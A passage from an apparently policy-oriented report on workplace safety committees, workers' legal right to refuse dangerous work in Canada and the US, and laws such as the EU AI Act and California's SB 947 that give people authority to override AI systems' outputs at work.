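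The registers seem to have been a poor guide to safety in general. Across factories, the recorded injury rate had almost no correlation (0.024) with the score on the safety checklist. Clinic visits were a slightly better guide, since factories with better scores had somewhat fewer of them (a correlation of -0.17).

A hospital could easily misread its figures in the same way. If reports of AI errors double after it asks its safety committee to look into AI, the software may have got worse, or nurses may have started to think reporting was worth the trouble. The hospital would need a measure that does not depend on reports, such as a regular check of a random sample of the software's outputs.

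### How stronger committees helped

Boudreau found most support for the simplest explanation, that managers and workers exchanged more information. At the second visit, 56 per cent of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Programme committees met about twice a quarter instead of 1.3 times, and their minutes shifted from general phrases such as "fire safety" towards decisions and risk assessments. But worker members did not report speaking up more in meetings, so managers may have supplied much of the extra discussion.

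There was little sign that workers gained bargaining power. Those in the programme's factories did not think their committees had more authority over safety or responded better to their concerns. So a committee that can only recommend may still be useful, at least when managers don't know about a hazard and can fix it cheaply. It would probably have helped much less with Robodebt, where senior officials already had evidence that the debts were wrong.

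The benefits also seem to have depended on how well managers already ran the factory. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers held production meetings with workers. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in factories with more frequent meetings and by 0.08 in the others. Safety rose by 0.23 and 0.06 respectively, but this difference could be due to chance. Workers in the factories with less frequent meetings became less satisfied with their jobs, possibly because the committee showed them how little their employer was willing to change.

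Employers seem to have lost little. There was no detectable effect on wages, employment or output per hour, and productivity probably did not fall by more than about 3.4 per cent.

The researchers returned a few months after the intensive checking had ended. The programme's factories still complied better with the law than the other factories, by about the same amount as before. Their lead in safety had halved to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The effect may have been fading, but the other factories had also improved, perhaps because their managers expected the programme to reach them next. The trial included only 80 factories, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

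Some committees remained inactive even under close supervision. Thirty-six factories had started the programme before the second visit, but 13 of their committees had still not assessed any risks. The Alliance's records listed all 13 as having done so. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

### Why having a committee predicts so little

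Most other research compares workplaces that happen to have committees with workplaces that don't. Boden and colleagues surveyed 290 large Massachusetts manufacturers in 1981, received replies from 127, and looked up the firms' OSHA records. Among unionised firms, having a joint committee was not related to how often workers complained to OSHA or to how many serious violations inspectors found per hour.

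Boden and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cooke and Gautschi that followed 113 manufacturers in Maine from 1970 to 1976. Firms that set up a committee lost slightly less working time to injuries, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Since 1994 Pennsylvania has given firms with a certified joint committee a 5 per cent discount on the insurance that covers injured workers. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at others. Injuries did fall at firms that trained their committee members as required, but so many firms broke the rules that the programme as a whole had no detectable effect.

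These comparisons can mislead because employers do not set up committees at random. In Pennsylvania, firms with higher injury rates and firms in dangerous industries were more likely to join. Suppose a sawmill sets up a committee and cuts its injuries from 12 a year to 9, while an office supplier of the same size has no committee and 6 injuries a year. The sawmill would still have 50 per cent more injuries than the office supplier, although its committee had cut them by a quarter.

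Selection bias can also make committees look more effective than they are. A conscientious employer may set up a committee and also buy better equipment, and the equipment may explain the improvement in safety. Liu and colleagues matched similar firms to reduce these problems, but matching can only account for measured differences. The firms that trained their committee members may have taken safety more seriously in other ways. Boudreau's trial avoids the problem because it assigned factories to the programme at random.

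The other difficulty is that committees differ widely in how much they do. If one committee in four is active and reduces injuries by 12 per cent while the rest do nothing, the average reduction is 3 per cent, which most studies are too small to detect.

What committees do seems to matter more. In Boden and colleagues' interviews, members rated their committee as more effective if management was committed to safety and if the committee regularly reviewed a wider range of material, such as accident reports and test results. Its age, its size, how often it met and how it chose its members made no clear difference. Firms with higher-rated committees also had fewer complaints and fewer serious violations.

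That last comparison covered only 12 firms, and people at a safe workplace may wrongly credit their committee for that safety. Almost all members, 94 per cent, said that their committee had improved health and safety. An employer who wants to know whether a committee works should therefore not rely on asking its members.

### The claim that committees halve injuries

One estimate greatly influenced policy in Britain. In 1995, Reilly and colleagues published an analysis of a 1990 survey of 432 manufacturing workplaces. They estimated that there were 10.6 serious injuries a year per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting anyone, and 5.7 fewer where a union chose all the employee members of a safety committee. British safety authorities cited the study as showing that union safety representatives and joint committees were associated with over 50 per cent fewer injuries.

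Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce this result from the same survey. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 without consultation and 4.5 with a fully union-appointed committee, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The original analysis tried to separate the effects of about 42 variables, including 19 industries and 11 regions, using 432 workplaces. Two of the eight types of safety arrangement had only 13 workplaces each, so a few unusual ones could change the result. Nichols and colleagues concluded that small differences in how they had sorted the workplaces were enough to produce very different results.

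The researchers then grouped all joint arrangements together and compared them with management acting alone. The 1990 survey gave 2.9 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 3.4 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A similar survey from 1998 showed a small difference that could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers used a method meant to account for dangerous workplaces being more likely to set up committees, the 1998 survey gave 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without.

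So the apparent benefit ranges from almost nothing to more than a quarter, depending on the method. Another analysis of the 1998 survey, by Fenn and Ashby, found more reported injuries and illnesses in workplaces with unions and joint arrangements. That could be because the arrangements fail, because dangerous workplaces adopt them, or because workers report more when they are in place. All these studies count recorded injuries, so none can easily separate increased reporting from the other two explanations.

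Nichols and colleagues still thought the evidence supported the general conclusion that employers should not leave safety to management alone. Even that conclusion seems stronger than their figures justify, though it fits the Bangladeshi trial.

In *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, a later report for Britain's safety regulator, Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) examined why some arrangements work better than others. They reviewed earlier research and studied ten cases in the chemical and construction industries. They concluded that worker representation needs strong laws, outside inspection, committed senior managers, competent risk assessment, and representatives who are independent of management, have union support and stay in touch with the people they represent. Most of the ten cases lacked these conditions.

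### Cooperation without a committee

A larger trial in Chile suggests that some of the benefit may come from cooperation rather than the committee itself. For *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (2026), Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues worked with a safety organisation that had recently inspected 12,761 firms with up to 50 workers each. They sent managers at randomly chosen firms a letter about teamwork on safety, along with 20 pamphlets to share with staff. The pamphlets told workers that their manager had received a safety plan, named the firm's main risks and suggested precautions.

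Accidents per worker fell by 15 per cent compared with firms that received nothing, and the effect was still there 15 months later. Firms also sent more workers on safety courses, which explains only part of the fall.

This is a remarkable effect for a letter and some pamphlets. The trial did not compare pamphlets with committees, and its firms were much smaller than Boudreau's factories, so it doesn't show that pamphlets work better. But telling workers what the inspectors had told their boss may be an important part of a good committee's work.

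The pamphlets worked only at firms with low turnover, perhaps because at firms with high turnover neither side expected to be there long enough to benefit from cooperating. Brahm and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, but it's a bad sign for warehouses and delivery firms that rely on short-term staff, where software often directs the work.

### What a committee would need to handle AI

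NZCTU's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025), a guide for New Zealand unions, suggests that unions and employers discuss AI in a dedicated forum or through an existing channel such as the health and safety committee. *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), from the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, recommends sharing responsibility for overseeing AI within an organisation. Both are proposals, and neither describes a committee that has tried it. Kaiser Permanente's joint task force with its unions is similar.

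A safety committee set up to deal with hazards from machines and chemicals would need some new tools to check AI systems, because its members can't find a faulty risk score by walking round the workplace.

| What the committee needs | What it has for physical hazards | What it would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of AI systems | A list of machines and chemicals | Decide which systems to examine first |
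| Logs of what each system produced and what staff did | Accident reports and air measurements | Check samples of outputs, including ones nobody complained about |
| Notice of changes | Warning that a new machine is arriving | Compare results before and after an update |
| Technical help | Noise and air-quality specialists | Test for faults that members can't see |
| A reply by a fixed date | The same | Find out whether the employer or the developer will act |

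An inventory of a workplace's AI systems can be hard to compile. *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (Institute for Work & Health, 2025) reports on a survey of 810 safety professionals in two Canadian provinces. About a quarter said that their organisation used AI for health and safety, about half said that it didn't, and the rest did not know. If safety specialists are unsure about AI in their own field, committee members probably know even less about software that schedules shifts or ranks patients.

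A committee with access to an AI system's logs could find some large faults quickly. Epic's sepsis model, for example, missed two-thirds of cases. If a hospital committee using that model had checked the records of 60 patients who turned out to have sepsis, it would have found about 40 for whom no alert had appeared. This check wouldn't depend on nurses noticing missing alerts or require committee members to know how the model works.

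A committee working this way could not detect a small bias, because that can take thousands of cases and someone who knows how to analyse them. Committees at some of the Massachusetts firms could already hire consultants or order tests, so letting a committee bring in a statistician would only modestly extend that power.

A committee that meets once a quarter could learn of a software update almost three months after it began to affect patients. To prevent this, the employer would have to tell members about important changes before they happen, and members would need a way to call a meeting early.

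A safety committee's legal remit may not cover a case like Adam Hart's, which concerned a patient's safety. These committees generally deal with dangers to workers, so a hospital would have to widen its committee's remit or have it work with the people responsible for patient safety.

Employers will also be unable to carry out some recommendations, because only the developer can change the model. In Bangladesh, stronger committees seem to have improved the use of guards and protective equipment without speeding up expensive building repairs. Committees that deal with AI may likewise get protocols changed more easily than software. Requiring employers to reply to recommendations would help more if they also had to pass technical complaints to the developer and show the committee the answer.

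An outsider also has to check that the committee is doing its job. Pennsylvania's discount rewarded firms for having a certified committee, and many then ignored the rules. The Alliance asked for evidence of each activity and could take away a factory's orders, yet its records were still wrong about 13 committees. An inspector checking whether a hospital's committee really oversees AI would learn more from the last few outputs the committee examined, and what the hospital did about them, than from its minutes.

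## The right to refuse dangerous work

The right to refuse lets workers decline a task they believe is dangerous, without punishment, until someone has investigated. They can use it immediately, whereas a joint safety committee may not meet for weeks. All Canadian safety laws include the right, and most of the evidence on it comes from Canada and concerns physical danger. Workers seldom use it, and nobody seems to have measured well whether it prevents injuries. It could help a worker deal with an erratic robot, but it is much less suited to a punishing quota or a misleading medical alert.

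### A refusal in Ontario

Suppose a warehouse robot in Ontario lurches towards the packer who is loading it. Under the procedure in the Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work*, her refusal would go like this:

1. The packer has reason to believe that the robot is likely to endanger her or another worker.
2. She immediately tells her supervisor that she is refusing and why, then waits in a safe place nearby.
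3. The supervisor investigates at once, in front of her and a worker representative, who is usually a member of the joint safety committee. If this settles the matter, she goes back to work.
4. If she has reasonable grounds to believe that the robot is still dangerous, she can continue to refuse. She, the employer or someone acting for either of them then calls a government inspector.
5. The inspector investigates, consults both sides and decides in writing whether the robot is likely to endanger anyone. If it is, the inspector will typically order the employer to fix it. If not, she has to return to work.

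While waiting for the inspector, the employer can offer the job to another worker. A manager must tell the second worker about the refusal and the reason for it, with a worker representative present. The second worker can also refuse, but if they accept, the robot may keep running.

The employer can't punish the packer for refusing. The ministry considers her still at work during the supervisor's investigation, so the employer must pay her for that time. Later, the employer can give her other reasonable work.

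Under section 43 of Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, police officers, firefighters, prison staff and many health workers have a narrower right to refuse. They can't refuse work if the danger is a normal part of their job or if refusing would directly endanger someone else.

### How other laws differ

American workers have a much weaker right to refuse. Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell were maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, where they had to clear fallen objects from a wire screen about six metres above the floor. Several workers had fallen partly through the screen before one fell to his death in June 1974. Deemer and Cornwell complained to managers and asked the safety director how to contact OSHA. He told them, but warned that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The next night, their foreman ordered them to work on an old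 section of the screen. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and gave them written reprimands.

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation that protected two men who had refused dangerous work. The regulation applies only if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time for an inspection or another official remedy. The worker must refuse in good faith, have no reasonable alternative and, where possible, have already asked the employer to correct the danger. Outside these conditions, the regulation gives workers no right to walk away from a job they think is unsafe. Employers do not have to pay workers for the time they refuse to work.

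An Ontario worker can get an official decision during the refusal, while an American worker has to refuse first and find out later whether the law protected them. Deemer and Cornwell waited more than five years for the Supreme Court's ruling. The official process for fixing the screen was also slow. The government cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty, but a review commission upheld the citation only after nearly five years and then gave the company another six months to correct the hazard.

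Canada's federal law covers about 1.4 million employees in industries such as banking, airlines and railways. The Government of Canada's *Right to refuse dangerous work* describes a longer procedure than Ontario's. The employer, the joint committee and finally the labour minister can each investigate. The federal law also restricts replacements more than Ontario's does. The employer can't give the job to anyone else until the internal investigations are over and the minister has the case, and then only to a qualified worker who knows about the refusal and will not be in danger.

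British Columbia's rule protects the widest group of people. Nobody may carry out work that they have reasonable cause to believe would create "an undue hazard to the health and safety of any person", according to the text published by WorkSafeBC, the province's safety regulator, so refusing is a duty as well as a right. Ferguson (2022) reported that, before August 2022, the rule did not explicitly require an employer to tell a replacement that a colleague had refused the job. The employer must now do so in writing. According to WorkSafeBC's *Regulation amendments for refusal of unsafe work*, the notice must give the first worker's reason for refusing and the employer's reason for thinking the job is safe.

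| | Ontario | Canada (federal) | British Columbia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be in danger | The worker or, if equipment is the problem, another worker | The worker or a fellow employee | Anyone | The worker |
| How great the danger must be | Likely to endanger | An imminent or serious threat to life or health | An undue hazard | Death or serious injury, with no time for official help |
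| Who settles a dispute | A government inspector | The labour minister, after internal investigations | A WorkSafeBC officer | A court, if the government sues |
| When someone else can do the job | While waiting for the inspector | After the minister has the case | During the investigation, with written notice | The regulation has no rule on this |

### When representatives can stop the work

A refusal normally protects only the person who refuses. Ontario also lets committee members with special training and certification stop dangerous work for everyone. This usually takes two members, one representing workers and one representing management. Both must conclude that someone is breaking the safety law, that this endangers a worker, and that any delay could seriously endanger a worker. The employer must then stop the work immediately, and only the two members or an inspector can cancel the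 order. If the members disagree, either can call an inspector.

A certified member can stop the work alone only if the employer has agreed to this in writing or the province's labour board has ruled that the two-person procedure does not protect the employer's workers well enough. The board can also remove the certification of a member who uses this power recklessly or in bad faith.

Safety representatives elsewhere can halt work without a manager's agreement. If work poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health, Sweden's Work Environment Act lets a representative halt it until the authorities decide. Australia's model safety law gives trained representatives a similar power, though they must usually consult the employer first.

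Stopping the whole job prevents the employer from giving the refused work to someone else, and a worker who is afraid to refuse can ask a representative to act instead. But Ontario allows such a stoppage only when safety law has been breached, and few safety rules cover how an AI system should behave. Two committee members worried about a robot's software might have to argue that the employer had broken its general duty to take reasonable precautions, which is easier to dispute than a missing machine guard.

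Some company policies give every worker "stop-work authority". After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, executives of BP and of Transocean, another company on the rig, told Congress that anyone on board could have halted work. *Hazard or Hardship*, a history of the right to refuse (Hilgert, 2013), contrasts this with a mechanic's account to investigators. The mechanic recalled that when workers argued over safety about ten hours before the explosion, BP's representative said, in effect, "this is how it's going to be". Such policies do little if a manager can overrule a worker who wants to stop.

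### How workers use the right

Formal refusals are rare. The textbook *Health and Safety in Canadian Workplaces* cites a 2018 survey in which fewer than one in ten workers in Alberta had refused unsafe work in the previous year. Only a quarter of those who refused said the employer made the work safer as a result, and a fifth said the employer punished them. More often, the employer did nothing or gave the job to someone else. The workers reported these outcomes themselves, and some may have been wrong about the danger.

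The right to refuse may protect workers even though they rarely use it, because the threat of a refusal, like the threat of a report, may lead a supervisor to fix a machine before anyone refuses to use it. But the textbook reports that workers more often avoid danger quietly, by changing how they do a job, turning down overtime or calling in sick. *Fear Factory*, a study of 2,000 Alberta workers, reports that fear of retaliation also discourages formal refusals.

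Canadian officials once used the results of federal refusals to argue for changing the law. One told members of Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that 80 per cent of refusals over the previous ten years had turned out to involve no danger. An official later explained, in a remark also on openparliament.ca, that the refusals "weren't deemed illegitimate". The figure meant only that more than 80 per cent of the official decisions had found no danger. It did not show that most of the workers had abused the right, since a worker can have good reason to fear a machine that turns out to be safe.

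The figure also leaves out refusals that never reached an official. Suppose 100 workers refuse a task. Employers fix the problem in 70 cases, and officials find danger in 6 of the other 30. Officials would have found no danger in 80 per cent of their decisions, even though 76 of the 100 refusals led to a fix or a finding of danger. Employers may settle far fewer cases, as the Alberta survey suggests, but the official figure doesn't show how many.

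The right to refuse can be worth having even if most refusals are mistaken. Suppose each refusal stops a machine for two hours and costs $1,000, and only one in five is necessary. If that one removes a one-in-ten chance of an injury that would cost $200,000, the five refusals cost $5,000 and save an expected $20,000.

### What counts as danger

The government changed the federal definition of danger in October 2014. The old definition covered any existing or potential hazard that could reasonably be expected to cause injury or illness before someone corrected it. The new one requires "an imminent or serious threat to the life or health" of the person exposed. Officials said the change would match the definition to how tribunals already read the old one. They also wanted employers and workers to settle more refusals themselves.

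Critics feared that the new definition would put workers' lives at risk. Roper Greyell's *Right To Refuse Unsafe Work* (2017), an article by a law firm that advises employers, concluded from the first two tribunal decisions that the change was minor. The tribunal read "imminent" to mean that the hazard would probably cause injury or illness within minutes or hours. A "serious" threat could take months or years to cause harm, but the harm had to be serious. The tribunal also ruled out low risks and root causes such as an employer's policies and programmes. Excluding root causes could matter a great deal for AI, because employers often use AI to carry out a policy.

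Quebec's inspectors narrowed the right without any change to its wording, through their decisions about what counted as a danger and which working conditions were normal. *Le droit de refus, cinq ans après* (Renaud and Saint-Jacques, 1986) traces how the inspectors handled more than 1,200 refusals in the first five years. Workers therefore need to know the past decisions as well as the law to understand what they can refuse. Quebec has since developed tests for what is normal, and a guide from the health-care union FIQ (2017) lists questions that nurses and other staff can use to judge their own case.

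The same words can also mean different things in different provinces. In 2020, Alberta adopted the phrase "undue hazard", which British Columbia already used, but defined it as a "serious and immediate threat" to someone's health and safety. That definition makes it hard for workers to refuse work that causes disease slowly.

Hilgert objects to the international standard for a similar reason. The ILO's 1981 safety convention protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Hilgert argues that this framework fails workers, and that the more basic issue is who decides what is hazardous. Legislators, regulators and judges usually do, but workers have often fought to decide for themselves. For example, an 1893 agreement covering eight Appalachian coal mines let a miner refuse to work if he thought the mine was dangerous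 because the bosses had not supplied enough timber to support it.

Some of Hilgert's cases show what a strict threshold leaves out. Deborah Scott, a dialysis assistant in Minnesota, was six months pregnant when her doctor told her to avoid a sterilising chemical she used at work. She refused to work with it again, and the hospital put her on unpaid leave. In Britain, a tribunal decided that a journalist who turned down a war-zone assignment had not been in imminent danger, because he was still in London. Hilgert chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often the law fails people.

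In Ontario, a worker's belief that their work is dangerous is enough to pause it, and an inspector then decides whether they have to resume. This seems a reasonable compromise, because if workers had the final say, a mistaken worker could keep a safe machine idle indefinitely. The procedure works less well when the inspector can't see the danger or the legal definition of danger doesn't cover it.

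### Whether refusals prevent injuries

There seems to be no strong estimate of how the right to refuse affects injury rates. People in dangerous jobs have more reason to refuse, so comparing workers who refuse with workers who don't has the same problem as comparing workplaces with and without committees. Canadian lawmakers also treated the right as one of three, along with the rights to know about hazards and to take part in safety decisions, so their effects are hard to separate. The closest evidence is probably Johnson and colleagues' finding that banning retaliatory firing reduced injuries, but that study was not specifically about refusals.

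The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program, 2026* (2026) reports that planned inspections uncovered 12,494 violations in 2023–24, while workers' complaints led to only 136. We can learn little about refusals from this comparison, because an inspector may record many minor violations in a single visit, whereas a refusal usually concerns one immediate danger. Still, the figures suggest that a government should not rely on workers' objections in place of inspections.

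### Applying the right to AI

There seems to be no published decision about a worker who formally refused to work with an AI system or a robot. Adam Hart's refusal to follow the sepsis protocol comes close, but he was defying a superior rather than invoking a safety law. Three hypothetical systems can still help show how the laws would apply: a robot that moves unpredictably, software that sets an unsafe pace, and a clinical tool that endangers patients.

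| | Erratic robot | Unsafe pace | Dangerous clinical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger imminent? | Yes, when someone is within reach | Usually not, because strain builds up | It can be, within minutes |
| Who is in danger? | The worker and colleagues | The worker | The patient |
| Could refusing endanger someone? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the patient goes without treatment |
| Where the right fits best | Most places | Canada's federal law, but only if serious injury is likely | British Columbia and Quebec |

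### A robot that moves unpredictably

A heavy robot arm that swings without warning is the easiest case. It could hurt the worker or a colleague within minutes, so it fits the Ontario and federal Canadian rules. It could also meet the American test if it might kill or seriously injure someone and the employer had ignored a request to fix it. A small delivery robot that might bruise an ankle probably would not meet the American test.

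An employer might argue that working near moving robots is a normal part of the job. That would be a reasonable answer to a worker who disliked robots in general, but much less reasonable to one who refused because a robot had started moving in ways its operators could not predict.

Proving the fault could be difficult. If the arm swings wrongly about once in a 40-hour week, an inspector who watched it for an hour would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of seeing it, and might conclude that the arm was safe. The robot's movement logs would be much better evidence, as would a record of recent software updates. Other robots running the same software may have the same fault, so stopping one may not be enough.

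A refusal can also lead to a dispute after the employer agrees that the machine is unsafe. In October 2021 Evan Ansley, who tested steel pipe in Alberta, refused to use a hydraulic press that was not shutting down properly. No AI was involved, but the danger resembled that of a faulty robot. His employer agreed that the press was unsafe and told him to work at a washing station instead. He said he had no training for that job and refused it too, even after the employer offered him an experienced helper. The employer then sent him home without pay because of this second refusal.

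Ansley complained that his employer was punishing him for refusing. A government officer rejected the complaint because Ansley had not proved it, but the labour board sent the case back because the law put the burden of proof on the employer. The board did not decide whether the washing station had been safe. A worker who refuses to work beside a robot could face the same dispute if the only other job available is one they don't know how to do.

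### Software that sets an unsafe pace

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research that drew partly on thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those who worked alongside robots called the job less physically exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two to three times as fast as workers in warehouses without robots. The work was also more repetitive. Because the posts were voluntary, they may not represent Amazon's whole workforce.

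Suppose software raises a picker's target from 100 items an hour to 250. No single pick is dangerous, but several months at that speed could injure her shoulder. Refusing the new target would almost certainly fail the American test, because she would have time to ask OSHA for an inspection. Ontario's grounds for refusal cover dangerous equipment, the physical condition of the workplace, violence and some breaches of safety law, but not workload itself. She could argue that the handheld scanner that sets her pace is dangerous equipment, though an inspector might not accept that.

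Canada's federal law would give her a better chance, because it does not require a serious threat to be immediate. But her employer could argue that the quota is a policy, and the tribunal has excluded policies as root causes. She would do better to refuse a specific activity, such as lifting heavy boxes at that speed, than to refuse the quota. If the pace were making her dizzy in a hot warehouse, the danger would be imminent and her case would be much stronger.

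Pace-setting software could also undermine the rule on replacements. If a picker refuses a task, the software may send it to the next available person, who will not know about the refusal. An employer would need to program the system to hold back refused tasks until a manager has given the required warning.

Workers have often protected themselves by slowing down without telling anyone, and the software may make this harder too. *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, from the European Union's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes warehouse systems that track workers' movements, mistakes, breaks and the time they take to complete an order. Such a system may record a worker as unproductive when she slows down to protect her shoulder.

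A legal limit on pace would give workers something firmer to rely on. *We're Not Robots* (Rozmysłowicz, 2025) compares warehouse quota laws in five US states with a Polish standard that limits how much energy workers may burn on the job. An inspector can check a workload against such a limit without deciding whether an injury is imminent. Where committee members have stop-work powers like Ontario's, a breach could also help them justify halting the work.

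Workers can sometimes achieve more by refusing together. In August 2011, fewer than two dozen crane operators at the Slovenian port of Luka Koper walked out over growing tonnage and frequent accidents. Hilgert reports that their protest led to new safety protections in a collective agreement. They went on an unofficial strike rather than using the legal procedure, and their scarce skills let them disrupt the port in a way temporary warehouse staff usually can't. But they could challenge the pace of the whole operation, whereas a legal refusal normally concerns one person's task.

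### A clinical tool that endangers patients

Neither the American regulation nor Ontario's rule would have protected Hart's refusal, because the danger was to a patient. Ontario's rule covers only danger to the worker who refuses or to other workers.

British Columbia's rule covers danger to "any person", and a hospital union there tells its members they can refuse a task that puts "yourself or anyone else" at risk (HEU's *How to refuse unsafe work*). In Quebec, workers can refuse a task that would endanger another person, according to Mondaq's *Occupational health and safety*. Alberta's rule also covers danger to others, but only if the threat is serious and immediate. A nurse in Hart's position would have a reasonable argument in any of these provinces, though it is less clear how a workplace-safety inspector would judge a disagreement about medical treatment.

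The nurse would also have to be careful about what he refused. The patient's blood pressure was so low that leaving her untreated could have killed her. Under laws that forbid refusals that directly endanger someone else, he could lose his protection by refusing to treat her at all. Refusing only the fluid, while staying with her and calling a physician, would be much easier to defend. HEU similarly tells members that they are refusing a task, not refusing to work.

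The rule on replacements could protect the patient more than the refusal itself. If the charge nurse in British Columbia asked a colleague to give the fluid, the colleague would have to be told in writing why the first nurse objected. A note such as "dialysis patient, fluid may enter the lungs" could prevent the mistake. In an emergency, though, the charge nurse might not stop to write one.

Even British Columbia's rule would not cover many harmful AI decisions. A caseworker who thinks a benefits tool has wrongly cut off a claimant's payments would have to show that the cutoff endangers the claimant's health or safety, not just their finances. A tool that is slightly biased against one group may not produce any single decision that the caseworker could reasonably refuse to carry out.

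The official procedure is also too slow for a patient who needs treatment within minutes. It might protect the nurse from punishment afterwards, but someone at the bedside would still need the authority to set the protocol aside and choose a different treatment.

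## Authority to override an AI system's output

Overriding an AI system's output, unlike refusing a task, lets work continue, which matters when a patient has dangerously low blood pressure and needs treatment. Recent laws often mention human oversight, but most only require the employer to put a person somewhere in the process, and that person may be a manager rather than a frontline worker. The evidence in this section concerns workplace software rather than physical safety, and some of that software was much simpler than today's AI.

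### Ignoring, reversing and suspending

A nurse who decides not to act on an alert has ignored a suggestion. Reversing an automated decision is harder because it has already taken effect. If a delivery app has suspended a driver's account, for example, somebody has to restore it. Suspending the whole system means turning it off for everyone until someone fixes it.

| Power | Example | Who usually holds it |
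|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a suggestion | Giving no fluid after a sepsis alert | The frontline worker, unless a protocol turns the suggestion into an order |
| Reversing a decision | Restoring a claimant's payments | A supervisor or a separate review team |
| Suspending the system | Switching off the alerts across a hospital | Senior managers, or the developer |

Staff may be free to disagree with their employer's software but unable to change anything it does. National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses about this in early 2024. Among nurses whose workplaces used devices that capture images and sound from patients, for instance to score pain or assess wounds, 29 per cent said they could not change the AI's assessment, as Firth reported in *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Among those whose workplaces used software to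 predict complications or discharge needs, 40 per cent said they could not modify the scores. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* gives the 29 per cent figure without mentioning the devices, so it appears to cover everyone surveyed.

NNU was campaigning against the way hospitals use AI, and nurses who had experienced problems with it probably had more reason to respond. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to American nurses in general, though they suggest that some hospitals lock their scores.

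Workers who cannot change a score do not always have to follow it. Half the nurses said their employer used an algorithm to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed, and 69 per cent of those nurses said the algorithm's estimates conflicted with their own. A nurse who thinks an estimate is too low can still spend more time with that patient. But if the hospital uses the estimates to decide how many nurses to schedule, she needs someone else to reverse the staffing decision.

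An earlier NNU survey, which has the same sampling problem, asked more directly about overriding. According to the Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), about a quarter of 1,042 nurses said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 17 per cent could override it, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent were not allowed to.

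### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on overseeing "high-risk" systems, which include software that monitors and evaluates workers, helps decide who gets public benefits, or triages emergency patients.

Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them.

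Together, these articles cover ignoring or reversing a system's output and suspending the system. But the employer chooses the overseer, so a hospital could appoint someone in its data department, which would give the nurse at the bedside no authority. The articles also don't specify how much time an overseer must have, or expressly forbid an employer to punish one for overriding too often. An employer that has reason to think a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities, but no individual worker can carry out this duty alone.

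These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, after the European Commission proposed a delay, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on later dates. Under their agreement, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, including those that manage workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

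A separate EU directive on platform work covers app-based drivers and couriers. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive requires platforms to give their human overseers the authority to override automated decisions, and it protects those overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker still can't reverse that decision but can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

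### California's new laws

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on AI at work, including SB 947, which limits how employers can use automated systems to discipline and dismiss people. Its author calls it the No Robo Bosses Act (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*), and others call it the No Robot Bosses Act.

The Act, whose signed text is published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The Act does not define "primarily", but an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

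This gives the reviewer nearly a veto, but the reviewer is unlikely to be a frontline worker. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), it will probably be a manager or someone from human resources. The Act doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, and it lets them corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty scanner misses a quarter of the items a warehouse worker picks, and the software flags her as slow. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner's records will find that they match.

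The worker herself gets rights to information. The employer has to tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also describe, if she asks, the data about her that the system used. The employer can't punish her for using these rights, but the civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

The human-review rules apply only to discipline and dismissal. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with empathy-scoring software because of her hoarse voice. She could use the rules if Kaiser disciplined her primarily because of a low score, but not to correct the score beforehand.

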